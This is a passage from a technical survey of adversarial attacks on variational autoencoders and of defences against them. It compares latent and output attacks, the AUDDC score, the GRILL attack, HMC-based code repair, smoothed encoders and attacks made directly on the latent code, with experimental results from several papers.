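After training, an attacker can also use pixel distance as the objective to optimise, and a researcher can use it to measure the damage. Neither choice depends on the training loss. For example, one could train a VAE with cross-entropy, attack it by matching latent codes, and measure the damage by asking people which digit the reconstruction shows. The attacker's choice of objective matters because low damage could mean either that the model is robust or that the attack was poor.

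### Success without a threshold

An attack on a classifier either changes the label or doesn't. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues point out that an attack on a reconstruction has no such clear test of success. The output can move a little towards the target, stop halfway, or resemble the target with the wrong details. Getting closer to the target also requires a larger change to the input. Each attack therefore has two measurements, the output's distance from the target and the size of the input change, with no obvious way to weigh one against the other.

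One way to avoid this problem is to score attacks with a classifier. Kos and colleagues trained a small network to predict the digit from the latent code. They reconstructed each altered image, encoded the reconstruction again and classified the new code. They reported how often the predicted digit differed from the original and how often it matched the target.

In one experiment on MNIST, an attack altered each input until the classifier labeled its code as a 4, and it succeeded every time. After the extra pass through the model, none of the reconstructions counted as a 4, and most of them looked like 5s. The classifier can therefore assign a code to one digit while the decoder draws another.

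Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues object that this score needs labelled data and checks only the class of the output, not its appearance. Kos and colleagues themselves mention an attacker who wants the same digits in a different style, perhaps to help with a forgery. Their score would count even a perfect forgery as a failed attack, because the class would not change.

### The distortion-distortion curve

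Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues measure the whole trade-off instead of choosing a threshold. For one original $x$ and one target $x_t$, they run the attack with 51 values of the penalty constant $C$, from 0 to $2^{20}$. Each run gives one point on what they call a distortion-distortion plot. The horizontal axis shows the size of the input change, and the vertical axis shows the remaining distance between output and target, both in the L2 norm.

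To make different image pairs comparable, they rescale the axes. Let $z_0$, $z_\delta$ and $z_t$ be codes for the original, the altered image and the target. The rescaled coordinates are

$$u = \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\|x_t - x\|_2}, \qquad v = \frac{\|g(z_\delta) - x_t\|_2 - \|g(z_t) - x_t\|_2}{\|g(z_0) - x_t\|_2 - \|g(z_t) - x_t\|_2}.$$

At $u = 0$ the input is unaltered. At $u = 1$ the perturbation is as large as the difference between the two pictures, so the attacker could simply submit the target. At $v = 1$ the output is as far from the target as it was before the attack, and at $v = 0$ it is as close as the model's own reconstruction of the target. The area under the distortion-distortion curve (AUDDC) is

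$$\mathrm{AUDDC} = \int_0^1 v(u)\,du,$$

with straight lines joining the measured points. Values near 1 mean that the attack achieved little. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues report the area multiplied by 100.

If a model copies its input perfectly, an attacker can do no better than fade the original into the target, and the output matches the blended image exactly. The curve is then $v = 1 - u$, which gives a reference score of 50. Scores well below 50 indicate that the output approaches the target faster than the input does. For example, the curve $v = (1-u)^3$ has a score of 25 and starts three times as steeply as the curve for a perfect copier.

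The AUDDC averages over all input changes, including many that any viewer would notice. If a model's output jumped 40 per cent of the way to the target after a barely visible change, then stayed there until $u$ was almost 1, the model would score about 60. That is better than the perfect copier's score, although the model is more dangerous when input changes are small. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues also tried other summaries, such as the slope of a line fitted to the points, and found that the AUDDC agreed better with their own impression of the pictures.

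### Latent and output attacks on a VAE-GAN

Kos and colleagues compared latent and output attacks on VAE-GANs trained on three datasets. The latent attack changes an input so that its latent code matches the target's, while the output attack changes it so that its reconstruction matches the target's reconstruction, as measured by the VAE's training loss.

The largest difference appeared on SVHN, a dataset of small colour photographs of house numbers. With a 0 as the target, about 85 of 100 latent attacks produced a convincing zero, compared with about 5 of 100 output attacks. By the classifier-based score, latent attacks reached the target 0 in 48 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the original digit, and output attacks did so in 0 to 6 per cent.

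However, the latent attack changed the input more than the output attack did, with a mean L2 distortion of 2.80 compared with 2.36. Spread over the 3,072 numbers in an SVHN image, these are typical changes of about 13 and 11 brightness levels out of 255. The 19 per cent larger perturbation is unlikely to account for the seventeenfold difference in success, but the experiment does not rule out that it contributed.

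The penalty on input distortion may also have constrained one attack more than the other. Kos and colleagues gave it a weight of 10 in both attacks, but one attack adds it to a distance between codes and the other to a loss over pixels. These quantities have different scales, so the same weight can penalize distortion lightly in one attack and heavily in the other. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues guard against this problem by sweeping over 51 penalties.

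On MNIST the two attacks did about equally well. On CelebA the output attack gave better results with a smaller mean distortion, 8.98 against 9.78. Faces have no natural classes, so Kos and colleagues judged the CelebA results by eye. Testing only output attacks would have made the SVHN model look safe, and testing only latent attacks would have understated the damage on CelebA.

The choice of optimiser also matters. Kos and colleagues' output attack succeeded on MNIST when they optimised it over many steps. When they instead took a single untargeted step along the sign of the gradient, none of the ordinary VAE's MNIST reconstructions changed digit, and only two of the VAE-GAN's did. Tabacof and colleagues had reported that their own output attacks only blurred the reconstruction, whereas Kos and colleagues found a seemingly similar attack very effective.

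Latent attacks are also much faster because they skip the decoder. The latent attack took 242 seconds to generate 1,000 altered SVHN images, while the output attack took 895. This speed makes latent attacks attractive for large evaluations, even where an output attack would do more damage.

### Recurrent models under both attacks

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues tested the dependence on the attack more systematically. They attacked a plain VAE, a convolutional VAE and DRAW. DRAW is a recurrent VAE that builds up its image over several steps, optionally using an attention mechanism to focus each step on a small window of the image. They varied the dataset (MNIST, SVHN or CelebA), the size of the latent code, the number of DRAW steps, the use of attention and the layer under attack.

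That made 72 combinations, or treatments, and all treatments for a given dataset were tested on the same 20 image pairs. The latent attack used the KL divergence, and the output attack used the L2 distance. The table gives the AUDDC times 100, averaged over the datasets and code sizes, with 95 per cent confidence intervals that extend at most 3 points either way.

| Model | Latent attack | Output attack |
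|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 25 | 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 19 | 27 |
| DRAW, 1 step, attention | 33 | 37 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 95 | 47 |

For the first four models, the latent attack was slightly more damaging than the output attack. The output attack was far more damaging for the 16-step versions of DRAW. Under latent attack, DRAW with 16 steps and no attention looks far more robust than the plain VAE, but under output attack their scores are close, at 26 for DRAW and 27 for the VAE.

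The score of 95 probably reflects a failed optimisation. The attacker could always fade the original into the target without knowing anything about the model. If DRAW reconstructed each stage of the fade faithfully, this would bring its score down to about 50. At the end of the fade, the altered image is the target, so its latent distribution matches the target's exactly. A latent attack with no penalty on distortion should be able to find that solution, so a curve that stays near the top suggests that the optimiser stalled before reaching it.

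One possible reason is that DRAW samples a new code at each of its 16 steps, and each code depends on what the decoder has drawn so far. An attack on the codes therefore has to match a chain of 16 linked distributions instead of a single code. The output attack has to pass through the same chain, but it can use any sequence of codes that produces the target picture.

An attack proves that at least the damage it causes is possible, but a stronger attack might cause more. The lower score in each row is therefore the better estimate of the model's robustness, and it could still be too high. By the lower scores, moving from 1 to 16 steps raises DRAW's score from 19 to 26 without attention and from 33 to 47 with it. With latent attacks alone, the score would appear to rise from 19 to 75 and from 33 to 95.

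DRAW with attention and 16 steps remains the most robust of the six, so the original finding in its favour still holds, but in a weaker form. Its advantage varies considerably between datasets. Under output attack it scores 69 on MNIST, 40 on CelebA and 34 on SVHN. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that autoencoders are hard to attack because none of their attacks produced a good copy of the target without visibly distorting the input. That conclusion holds for the two objectives and one optimiser they used.

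### When the attack loses its gradient

Backpropagation computes the gradient that guides an attack by starting from the change in the output and multiplying by each layer's transposed Jacobian, from last to first. Any part of the signal along a direction with a singular value of 0.001 shrinks a thousandfold at that layer, and two such layers in a row can shrink it a millionfold.

Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *GRILL*, argue that this loss makes attacks on autoencoders stop early, so the models look more robust than they are. They call a layer ill-conditioned when its largest singular value is far larger than its smallest. An encoder has to discard information, so some ill-conditioning is unavoidable there, but training can also leave near-zero singular values in other layers.

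Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, use the term gradient masking for defences that hide useful gradients from an attacker. They report that several classifier defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 relied on it, and that researchers showed how to get round them soon afterwards. The same effect could arise in an autoencoder even if nobody intended a defence.

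However, if the whole model has low gain in some direction, a very small perturbation in that direction does little damage, and the attacker is right to ignore it. A small gradient is misleading only if the model is nonlinear, because its gain can then rise sharply once the perturbation is large enough.

Suppose a perturbation has two components, $a$ and $b$. Each unit of $a$ changes the output by 0.1. Each unit of $b$ moves the latent code by 3, but this movement doesn't affect the output until it exceeds 1, at which point the output jumps by 5. Near zero, the output has a slope only along $a$, so an output attack that starts there with an L2 budget of 0.5 uses the whole budget on $a$ and changes the output by 0.05. Using the same budget on $b$ would move the code by 1.5 and change the output by 5.

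GRILL, the attack that Ramanaik and colleagues propose, gives the optimiser a reason to explore $b$. Let $\phi_k(x)$ be the activations after layer $k$ of an autoencoder $f$ with $n$ layers. The attack maximises the product

$$\underbrace{\Delta\big(f(x+\delta), f(x)\big)}_{D}\ \cdot\ \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \Delta\big(\phi_k(x+\delta), \phi_k(x)\big)}_{S},$$

where $\Delta$ is a distance such as the L2 norm. The perturbation always uses its full budget. By the product rule, the gradient is $S\,\nabla D + D\,\nabla S$. The first term has the same direction as the output attack's gradient. The second includes gradients from every intermediate layer, and the gradient from layer $k$ does not have to pass through any of the layers after it.

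In the example, with the code as the only intermediate layer, the product is roughly $0.1a \times 3b$ before the jump. Within the budget, this product is largest when $a$ and $b$ are both about 0.35, which moves the code by 1.06, just enough to trigger the jump.

GRILL is not guaranteed to beat simpler attacks. With a budget of 0.4 in the same example, the product attack settles at $a = b = 0.28$ and moves the code by only 0.85, so the output hardly changes. A latent attack would put the whole budget into $b$, move the code by 1.2 and cause the jump. GRILL also cannot recover a signal that disappears in the first layer, because every gradient has to pass through that layer to reach the pixels.

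### GRILL's results without a defence

Ramanaik and colleagues mainly tested universal attacks, in which a single perturbation has to damage the reconstructions of many different images. In the 2026 revision, GRILL was compared with the strongest earlier attack. On NVAE, a VAE with latent codes at several levels of detail, it caused 38 to 57 per cent more damage. It caused 14 to 16 per cent more on DiffAE, an autoencoder whose decoder is a diffusion model (one that produces an image by removing noise step by step). It did little or no better on a beta-VAE or on a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of an image.

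These differences broadly fit the explanation. Several layers of NVAE have extremely small singular values, while only the last layer of DiffAE's encoder is ill-conditioned. The beta-VAE lies in between, with singular values that are small but not negligible, so the explanation would have predicted at least a modest gain.

Running the decoders of NVAE and DiffAE takes a lot of computation, so Ramanaik and colleagues attacked only the encoders and compared GRILL only with other latent attacks. The two positive results therefore show that earlier latent attacks understated the fragility of these models, but not how well an output attack based on pixel distance would have done.

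An earlier version of the work, where the attack was called ALMA, reported larger gains on some models and showed how much the choice of distance matters. The table gives its mean L2 damage at the largest budget for each model. The symmetric KL divergence used for NVAE measures the difference between two distributions in both directions. Cosine distance compares the directions of two codes and ignores their lengths.

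| Model | Latent attack with L2 distance | Best latent attack | ALMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| beta-VAE | 9.1 | 9.1 (L2) | 12.8 |
| NVAE | 8.2 | 35.6 (symmetric KL) | 60.1 |
| DiffAE | 49.9 | 89.0 (cosine) | 99.9 |

On NVAE, replacing L2 distance with the symmetric KL divergence more than quadrupled the damage of an ordinary latent attack. On DiffAE, replacing L2 with cosine distance increased the damage by 78 per cent, and ALMA added only a further 12 per cent. On beta-VAE, the gain of 40 per cent over the best latent attack appeared only at the larger budgets, and there was little or no gain in the revision. Testing a model properly therefore requires trying several distances as well as several layers.

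A separate problem is that the DiffAE perturbations are large. The universal attacks in the revision used L-infinity budgets of 0.21 to 0.30, but Ramanaik and colleagues do not state the range of pixel values. If pixels run from 0 to 1, these budgets allow changes of about 54 to 77 brightness levels out of 255. If they run from -1 to 1, a common choice for diffusion models, the budgets allow about 27 to 38 levels. Even 27 levels is more than three times the 8 allowed in the super-resolution attacks described earlier.

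Changes of this size spread across a face would very probably be visible, although the L-infinity budget alone does not determine whether a viewer would notice them. Ramanaik and colleagues call their attacks on individual DiffAE images imperceptible, but those attacks had a budget of 0.08. The universal budgets are 2.6 to 3.8 times larger, so the gain of 14 to 16 per cent does not show how well imperceptible perturbations would work.

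### Kinds of damage

A successful attack may blur the reconstruction, because the decoder averages over several possible images. It may instead produce a blend of the original and the target, or replace the content so that the receiver sees a clean picture of something else. That picture may not be the one the attacker wanted. For example, the MNIST attacks that targeted a 4 mostly produced 5s.

An L2 score does not distinguish between these outcomes. Suppose a black-and-white digit has a vertical stroke 20 pixels tall and 2 pixels wide, and again that ten extra white pixels would turn a 5 into a 6. The table below compares four possible changes to the reconstruction.

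| Change | L2 distance | Effect on a reader |
|---|---|---|
| The ten pixels turn mid-grey, halfway between 5 and 6 | 1.6 | The digit is ambiguous |
| The stroke's edges blur, with white falling to 0.75 and the black beside it rising to 0.25 | 2.2 | The digit is still clear |
| The ten pixels turn white | 3.2 | The 5 becomes a 6 |
| The whole stroke moves one pixel sideways | 6.3 | The digit is still clear |

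No distance threshold separates the harmful changes from the harmless ones. If the threshold is low enough for the harmful blend to exceed it, the harmless blur exceeds it too. If it is high enough for the harmless sideways shift to fall below it, so does the replaced digit. An attacker who maximises L2 distance from the original reconstruction would choose the shift, even though it would not mislead someone reading the digit.

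An L2 score is most likely to miss replaced content when few pixels change, as with the altered price in the contract. GRILL's evaluation on autoencoders measures damage only by L2 distance, so a 57 per cent increase could mean that more faces turned into other faces, or that already ruined faces became more distorted.

Distance to a chosen target is more informative than distance from the original, because an output very close to a picture of a zero almost certainly looks like that zero. It can still miss successes, because an output may show a clear zero with a different slant or thickness from the target. A classifier would label that output a zero, which is one reason to report both the distance to the target and the classifier's result.

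Pixel distance has the same weakness when it measures the change to the input. Kos and colleagues examined 12 latent attacks on SVHN images that targeted the digit 0, 11 of which produced a zero in the reconstruction. But two of the 12 altered inputs already looked like zeros, and two more could be read as either the original digit or a zero, depending on whether the viewer focused on the light or the dark areas. In those four cases, the attack may have changed what the picture shows, so reconstructing a zero may be correct.

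## The encoder's guess at the latent code as a point of failure

We can judge the encoder's output for an altered image against the true posterior over latent codes for that image. This posterior exists for every image, including altered ones, and the encoder only approximates it.

When a change $\delta$ turns an image $x$ into $x_a = x + \delta$, the encoder's distribution can move because the true posterior moved with the image or because the encoder approximates the posterior less well at $x_a$. The encoder's error at the altered image is $\mathrm{KL}(q_\phi(z|x_a)\,\|\,p_\theta(z|x_a))$. Training reduces this error on the training images but never evaluates it at $x_a$.

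Suppose a decoder produces a 3 at code $-1$ and an 8 at code $+1$, and the encoder maps an altered 3 to $+1$. The squared distance from the altered image is 4 to the decoder's 3 and 40 to its 8. With a pixel variance of 0.5, the log-probability of the altered image is 36 higher under code $-1$ than under $+1$. The prior density is the same at both codes, so the true posterior density is about $4 \times 10^{15}$ times higher at $-1$. The decoder could therefore be used to detect the encoder's error, but ordinary reconstruction doesn't compare the two codes.

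### The case for repairing the code

Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, base a defence on this comparison. They hypothesise that an attack makes the encoder produce codes with low probability under the true posterior. If the true posterior hardly changes, a good code can still be inferred from the altered image $x_a$, and drawing codes from $p_\theta(z|x_a)$ should give results close to those for the original.

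Their bound uses the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Let $q^{(t)}(z|x_a)$ be the distribution of the code after $t$ sampling steps that start from the encoder's output. The triangle inequality links the repaired code to the encoder's original one by way of the two true posteriors:

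$$\mathrm{TV}\big[q^{(t)}(z|x_a), q_\phi(z|x)\big] \le \mathrm{TV}\big[q^{(t)}(z|x_a), p_\theta(z|x_a)\big] + \mathrm{TV}\big[p_\theta(z|x_a), p_\theta(z|x)\big] + \mathrm{TV}\big[p_\theta(z|x), q_\phi(z|x)\big].$$

The first term on the right goes to zero as the number of steps grows. The last is the encoder's error on the clean image, which sampling cannot reduce. Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, turns the last two terms into KL divergences. For the middle one, Kuzina and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the two true posteriors is $o(\|\delta\|)$, meaning that it shrinks faster than the perturbation does. The final bound is

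$$\mathrm{TV}\big[q^{(t)}(z|x_a), q_\phi(z|x)\big] \le \mathrm{TV}\big[q^{(t)}(z|x_a), p_\theta(z|x_a)\big] + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z|x)\big)} + o\big(\sqrt{\|\delta\|}\big).$$

### Does the true posterior stay in place?

The $o(\|\delta\|)$ result holds for any family of distributions that varies smoothly with $x$, including the encoder's own. The KL divergence has its minimum of zero at $\delta = 0$, so its slope there is zero and it initially grows with the square of the perturbation. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the true posterior to move less than the approximate one.

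In the linear VAE, even the true posterior can shift a lot when the input changes slightly. With a data variance of 4 and a pixel variance of 0.01, changing the input by 0.2 gives a KL divergence of about 2.0. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance by 1.0, which is uninformative because that distance can never exceed 1. The encoder is exact here, so sampling would start from its target distribution and correct nothing. There is also nothing to correct in the model, since its gain is below 1. A large shift in the latent distribution is therefore not by itself evidence of an encoder error.

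A different argument gives the hypothesis better support. Suppose that some slow procedure always finds the code whose decoded image is closest to the input, and that the original's best reconstruction $g(z)$ lies at distance $d$ from $x$. That reconstruction is at most $d + \|\delta\|$ away from the altered image. The best reconstruction of the altered image must be at least as close, so the two reconstructions differ by at most

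$$2\,(d + \|\delta\|).$$

When the pixel variance is small, the true posterior concentrates near such best codes, apart from the influence of the prior. A single-pass encoder has no comparable limit. The limit for best codes is still loose when clean reconstructions are poor. With $d = 5$ and $\|\delta\| = 1$, it allows a change of 12, which could be enough to replace one digit with another.

### Sampling towards the true posterior

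Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a family of methods that draw from a distribution by taking many random steps, so that the chain visits each region in proportion to its probability. The steps depend only on ratios of probabilities, so the intractable $p_\theta(x_a)$ cancels out. Kuzina and colleagues use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which chooses its steps with the help of gradients. They define

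$$U(z) = -\log p_\theta(x_a|z) - \log p(z),$$

which is low where a code is plausible under the prior and decodes to something like the altered image. The procedure has five steps.

1. Encode the altered image and draw a starting code $z$ from $q_\phi(z|x_a)$.
2. Draw a random momentum $m$ from a standard normal distribution, like a push given to a ball on a landscape of height $U$. Record the energy $H = U(z) + \frac{1}{2}\|m\|_2^2$.
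3. Simulate the ball's motion in $L$ short steps of size $\eta$. Each step adds $-\frac{\eta}{2}\nabla U(z)$ to the momentum, moves the code by $\eta m$, and adds $-\frac{\eta}{2}\nabla U(z)$ again at the new position.
4. Accept the new code with probability $\min(1, \exp(H_{\text{old}} - H_{\text{new}}))$, and otherwise return to the old one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 $T$ times, then decode the final code.

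The defence requires no retraining, but it is slow. For MNIST, Kuzina and colleagues use $T = 500$ and $L = 20$, so each image needs about 10,000 gradients through the decoder, and inference takes 0.05 seconds instead of 0.0001. For faces from CelebA, 1,000 rounds with NVAE raise inference time from 0.43 to 63 seconds per image. The sampler also needs the altered image. In the compression scenario, the receiver has only the code, so the sender would have to run the sampler before transmission.

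### What the sampling repaired

Kuzina and colleagues used an untargeted latent attack, which alters an image to maximise the symmetric KL divergence between the encoder's distributions for the original and altered versions. They ran it for 50 gradient steps from ten random starts on each of 50 test images, and changed each pixel by at most 0.1 or 0.2. The score is the MS-SSIM between the two reconstructions, which is 1 when they are identical. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and ColorMNIST contains MNIST digits in seven colours. The beta-TCVAE is a VAE with an extra penalty on statistical dependence between the coordinates of the code. Each table cell gives the score without HMC, then with it.

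| Model and limit per pixel | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | ColorMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, 0.1 | 0.70, 0.88 | 0.59, 0.66 | 0.36, 0.96 |
| beta-VAE, 0.1 | 0.75, 0.84 | 0.52, 0.64 | 0.50, 0.92 |
| beta-TCVAE, 0.1 | 0.70, 0.79 | 0.52, 0.66 | 0.35, 0.96 |
| VAE, 0.2 | 0.36, 0.76 | 0.47, 0.54 | 0.19, 0.90 |
| beta-VAE, 0.2 | 0.50, 0.69 | 0.41, 0.50 | 0.38, 0.87 |
| beta-TCVAE, 0.2 | 0.45, 0.65 | 0.42, 0.52 | 0.20, 0.87 |

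These figures come from the paper's appendix; its main text gives higher scores for the undefended beta-VAE on ColorMNIST, 0.75 and 0.50. HMC improved every entry, greatly on ColorMNIST but only slightly on Fashion-MNIST. One possible reason for the small improvements is that the chain starts from the attacked code and can stay near it for a long time if every path to a better code passes through worse ones.

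HMC also raised the similarity scores of NVAE on MNIST and CelebA. The CelebA runs used a step size of 0.0001 and a single motion step per round, so the random part of the movement added up to only about 0.003 per coordinate over 1,000 rounds. Unless the gradients were very steep, the final code stayed close to the encoder's guess. The bound's first term assumes that the chain reaches the true posterior, which is doubtful on CelebA even though the improvement is real.

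The defence was much less successful at restoring labels. Kuzina and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the latent codes and attacked its predictions. On MNIST at a limit of 0.1, accuracy rose from 8 to 25 per cent with HMC. On ColorMNIST, digit accuracy rose from 4 to 16 per cent and colour accuracy from 6 to 68 per cent.

The defence reduced classification accuracy on unattacked inputs, although the paper's abstract states that it does not reduce performance on them. Accuracy fell from 90 to 76 per cent on MNIST and from 100 to 42 per cent for ColorMNIST digits. The classifier had learned from the encoder's means, and the sampled codes probably follow a different distribution. Reconstruction improved, with the squared error on clean MNIST images falling from 579 to 478.

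Kuzina and colleagues also tested the hypothesis more directly. They made 500 attacks on an MNIST model and computed how probable the attacked code was under the original image's true posterior, relative to the original code. The attacked codes were more probable after HMC, as the hypothesis predicts. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gave a p-value of 0.029. If each group held 500 values, it corresponds to a gap of only about 9 percentage points.

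### Attackers who anticipate the sampling

In the experiments above, the attacker has the encoder but does not know about the defence. Kuzina and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account by running HMC inside the attack and maximising the distance between the sampled codes. The attack failed, as the reconstructions of the original and altered images remained about as similar as the images themselves.

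When the limit per pixel was 0.6 to 1.0, the attack changed the digit in the input, for example from a 4 to a 0 or a 9. The true posterior then moves to the new digit, so the model should draw it. At smaller limits, the attack's failure is harder to interpret. Each gradient update runs a new random chain, which may take the code along a different path. This gives the attacker a noisy signal, which the optimiser may have been unable to follow. Kuzina and colleagues mention that stronger adaptive methods exist for classifiers and could be tried on VAEs.

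Ramanaik and colleagues later developed a stronger attack, GRILL, which combines distances at intermediate layers with the distance between outputs. They optimised universal perturbations with HMC in place. The table shows how much more L2 distortion GRILL caused than the strongest earlier attack. The TC-VAE penalises dependence between coordinates in the same way as the beta-TCVAE.

| Model | Gain without a defence | Gain with HMC in place |
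|---|---|---|
| NVAE | 38 to 57% | up to 102% |
| beta-VAE | little or none | up to 78% |
| TC-VAE | up to 13% | up to 35% |
| DiffAE | 14 to 16% | up to 15% |
| Masked autoencoder | little or none | none |

On three of the five models, the HMC defence weakened the earlier attack more than it weakened GRILL. Ramanaik and colleagues attribute this to HMC acting directly on the latent code, which suppresses the signal that earlier attacks rely on, while GRILL still receives gradients from earlier layers. Testing robustness with only the earlier attack would have overstated how well HMC protects these models.

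The percentages compare two attacks on the same defended model, so the defence can still be useful even when GRILL's gain is large. If an earlier attack causes a distortion of 40 without the defence and 10 with it, and GRILL causes 20 with it, GRILL's gain is 100 per cent, but the distortion is still half what the earlier attack caused without the defence. Ramanaik and colleagues report that total distortion was lower under the adaptive attacks. They chose the earlier attack for its strength against undefended models, and a different one might have done better against HMC.

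### Why training leaves the encoder unchecked

Sampling noise penalises a decoder whose output varies sharply with the latent code, but no comparable term penalises an encoder whose output varies sharply between training images. Kuzina and colleagues, for example, trained their VAEs for 300 passes over the data, so the decoder received 300 different codes for each image, even though the image given to the encoder never changed.

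A simple way to test an encoder is to draw a code, decode it, and pass the resulting image to the encoder, which should recover a code close to the first. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, report that an ordinarily trained VAE does not necessarily pass this test, even for typical images that its decoder generates. The encoder can therefore be inconsistent with its decoder even when no attacker has altered the input.

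Cemgil and colleagues' remedy is to train the model for consistency, using a Markov chain that alternates between encoder and decoder. This training works from the start or on a finished VAE, in which case it does not need the original training data because the decoder supplies the images. They found that the resulting encoders were less sensitive to adversarial perturbations.

An earlier method, the smooth encoder, assumes a type of attack in advance, creates an attacked version of each training image, and penalises the distance between the two images' latent distributions, according to *Robust VAEs via Generating Process of Noise Augmented Data* (Irobe, Aoki and colleagues, 2024). The table shows how often a linear classifier correctly identified the ColorMNIST digit from the latent code. Kuzina and colleagues took the figures for the smooth encoder and the autoencoding VAE from earlier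 work.

| Method | No attack | Limit 0.1 | Limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 100% | 4% | 2% |
| VAE with HMC | 42% | 16% | 11% |
| Smooth encoder, trained at 0.1 | 94% | 89% | 2% |
| Smooth encoder, trained at 0.2 | 95% | 92% | 87% |
| Autoencoding VAE | 97% | 88% | 55% |
| Autoencoding VAE with smooth encoder at 0.2 | 98% | 94% | 80% |

Changing how the encoder was trained preserved the label far better than repairing its output afterwards. The smooth encoder trained on attacks of size 0.1 was nearly useless against attacks of size 0.2, so its protection did not extend far beyond the attacks used in training. The autoencoding VAE lost accuracy more gradually as attacks grew.

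However, the scores are only for codes, and Kuzina and colleagues had no figures for how similar the reconstructions remained. The models also came from different implementations. The squared error was about 1,370 for the smooth encoders and the autoencoding VAE but 261 for the plain VAE, and Kuzina and colleagues suspected a mistake in the earlier papers. Smoothing itself is less likely to have caused this gap, because in Irobe and colleagues' own implementation a smooth encoder raised the squared error over that of a plain VAE by only 1.7 per cent on MNIST and 5.2 per cent on Fashion-MNIST.

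Training the encoder on more images may not help. Irobe and colleagues trained one VAE on MNIST and another on MNIST plus copies with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05. The noisy copies did not significantly improve accuracy under attack, and the average squared distance between the codes of a clean image and its noisy version rose from 0.89 to 3.24. This is probably because the second VAE was trained to reproduce each noisy copy, including the noise, so encoding the noise lowered the loss. The distances vary widely between images, though, and an overall expansion of the code space would also increase them.

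Their alternative, RAVEN, changes the prior so that it describes pairs of codes. It assumes that the codes of a clean image and its noisy copy both lie close to a shared point, at a distance set by a variance $\tau^2$. The resulting loss includes the penalty

$$\frac{1}{4\tau^2}\,\|\mu_\phi(x) - \mu_\phi(x')\|_2^2.$$

For MNIST, Irobe and colleagues set $\tau = 0.01$, which multiplies the squared distance between the two means by 2,500. The average squared distance between codes fell to 0.53. RAVEN was more accurate than the smooth encoder under latent attacks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and its squared error on clean MNIST images was 796, below the plain VAE's 862. Smoothing an encoder therefore need not worsen reconstruction, at least on small images. The experiments did not include output attacks, which could still exploit the decoder.

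### Attacks made directly on the code

An attacker who can alter the code after it leaves the encoder does not need to fool the encoder at all. Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, study this case. Starting from a code $z_0$, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\|z - z_0\|_2 \le \varepsilon}\ D\big(g(z), g(z_0)\big),$$

where $D$ is the squared error between the decoded images. The attacker needs access to the code and the decoder but never touches the input image. Lu and Chen assume that seeing the decoder's outputs is enough. Their experiments follow its gradient, however, which requires either the weights or an estimate from many queries.

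A budget on input changes keeps a viewer from noticing them, but nobody looks at a code, so a budget on code changes needs a different justification. An attacker who can rewrite the code freely could replace the kitten's code with the payment request's, and the decoder would reproduce the request correctly. A small $\varepsilon$ matters for security only if something restricts how much the attacker can change the code, such as limited power on a radio channel or a check on the received code. Otherwise the experiment only measures how sensitive the decoder is.

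Lu and Chen attacked VAEs trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, and on all three the damage grew with $\varepsilon$, the limit on the change to the latent code. At $\varepsilon = 1$, an attack on MNIST that aimed for a black image made the reconstructions almost entirely black. The size of this change is unclear because they define $\varepsilon$ as a Euclidean distance, but their algorithm moves every coordinate by 1 and then clips the result, which usually limits each coordinate separately. A change of 1 in each of the code's ten coordinates has a length of 3.2, about the length of a typical code drawn from the prior.

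Lu and Chen found that one type of VAE was no more robust to these attacks than its counterpart with deterministic codes, although noise in training penalises sharply varying decoders and would be expected to help. They measured robustness by an area associated with the curve of SSIM against attack strength, where a larger area means more robustness. The VAE scored 0.183 on MNIST and its deterministic counterpart 0.203. On CelebA the scores were almost equal, at 0.224 and 0.225. These results give no sign that the noise made the decoder more robust, but they do not establish that it harmed the decoder, because deterministic codes may be more spread out, which would make the same $\varepsilon$ a relatively smaller change.

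Disentangling methods, which encourage each coordinate of the code to represent a separate feature, also give different results for attacks on the input and attacks on the code. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, found that VAEs trained this way scored well against input perturbations. Kuzina and colleagues found that the beta-TCVAE did better than the plain VAE on MNIST at a limit of 0.2 but worse on Fashion-MNIST. For attacks on the code, Lu and Chen found that the SSIM area of a beta-TCVAE fell from 0.084 at $\beta = 1$ to 0.074 at $\beta = 50$, with little change up to $\beta = 10$. A VAE that resists input changes therefore may not have a decoder that tolerates altered codes.

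Neither HMC at the sender nor a smoother encoder can undo a change made to the code after encoding, so a fix must change the decoder or protect the code. Lu and Chen trained a decoder to reproduce the original image from codes attacked with $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The retrained model was considerably more robust as measured by LPIPS, but as measured by SSIM it beat the original model only against weak attacks and did worse against stronger ones.

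## How far a small input change can be amplified

A change to the input affects the output only through the latent code. The encoder turns a change in pixels into a change in the code, and the decoder turns that into a change in the output image. The total amplification therefore depends on how much the encoder and decoder each amplify the change, and researchers have tried to protect VAEs by limiting amplification in one or both.

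### Encoder gain times decoder gain

Decode the mean, so that the reconstruction is $f(x) = g(\mu(x))$. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the whole model is the product of the decoder's Jacobian and the encoder's:

$$J_f(x) = J_g(\mu(x))\,J_\mu(x).$$

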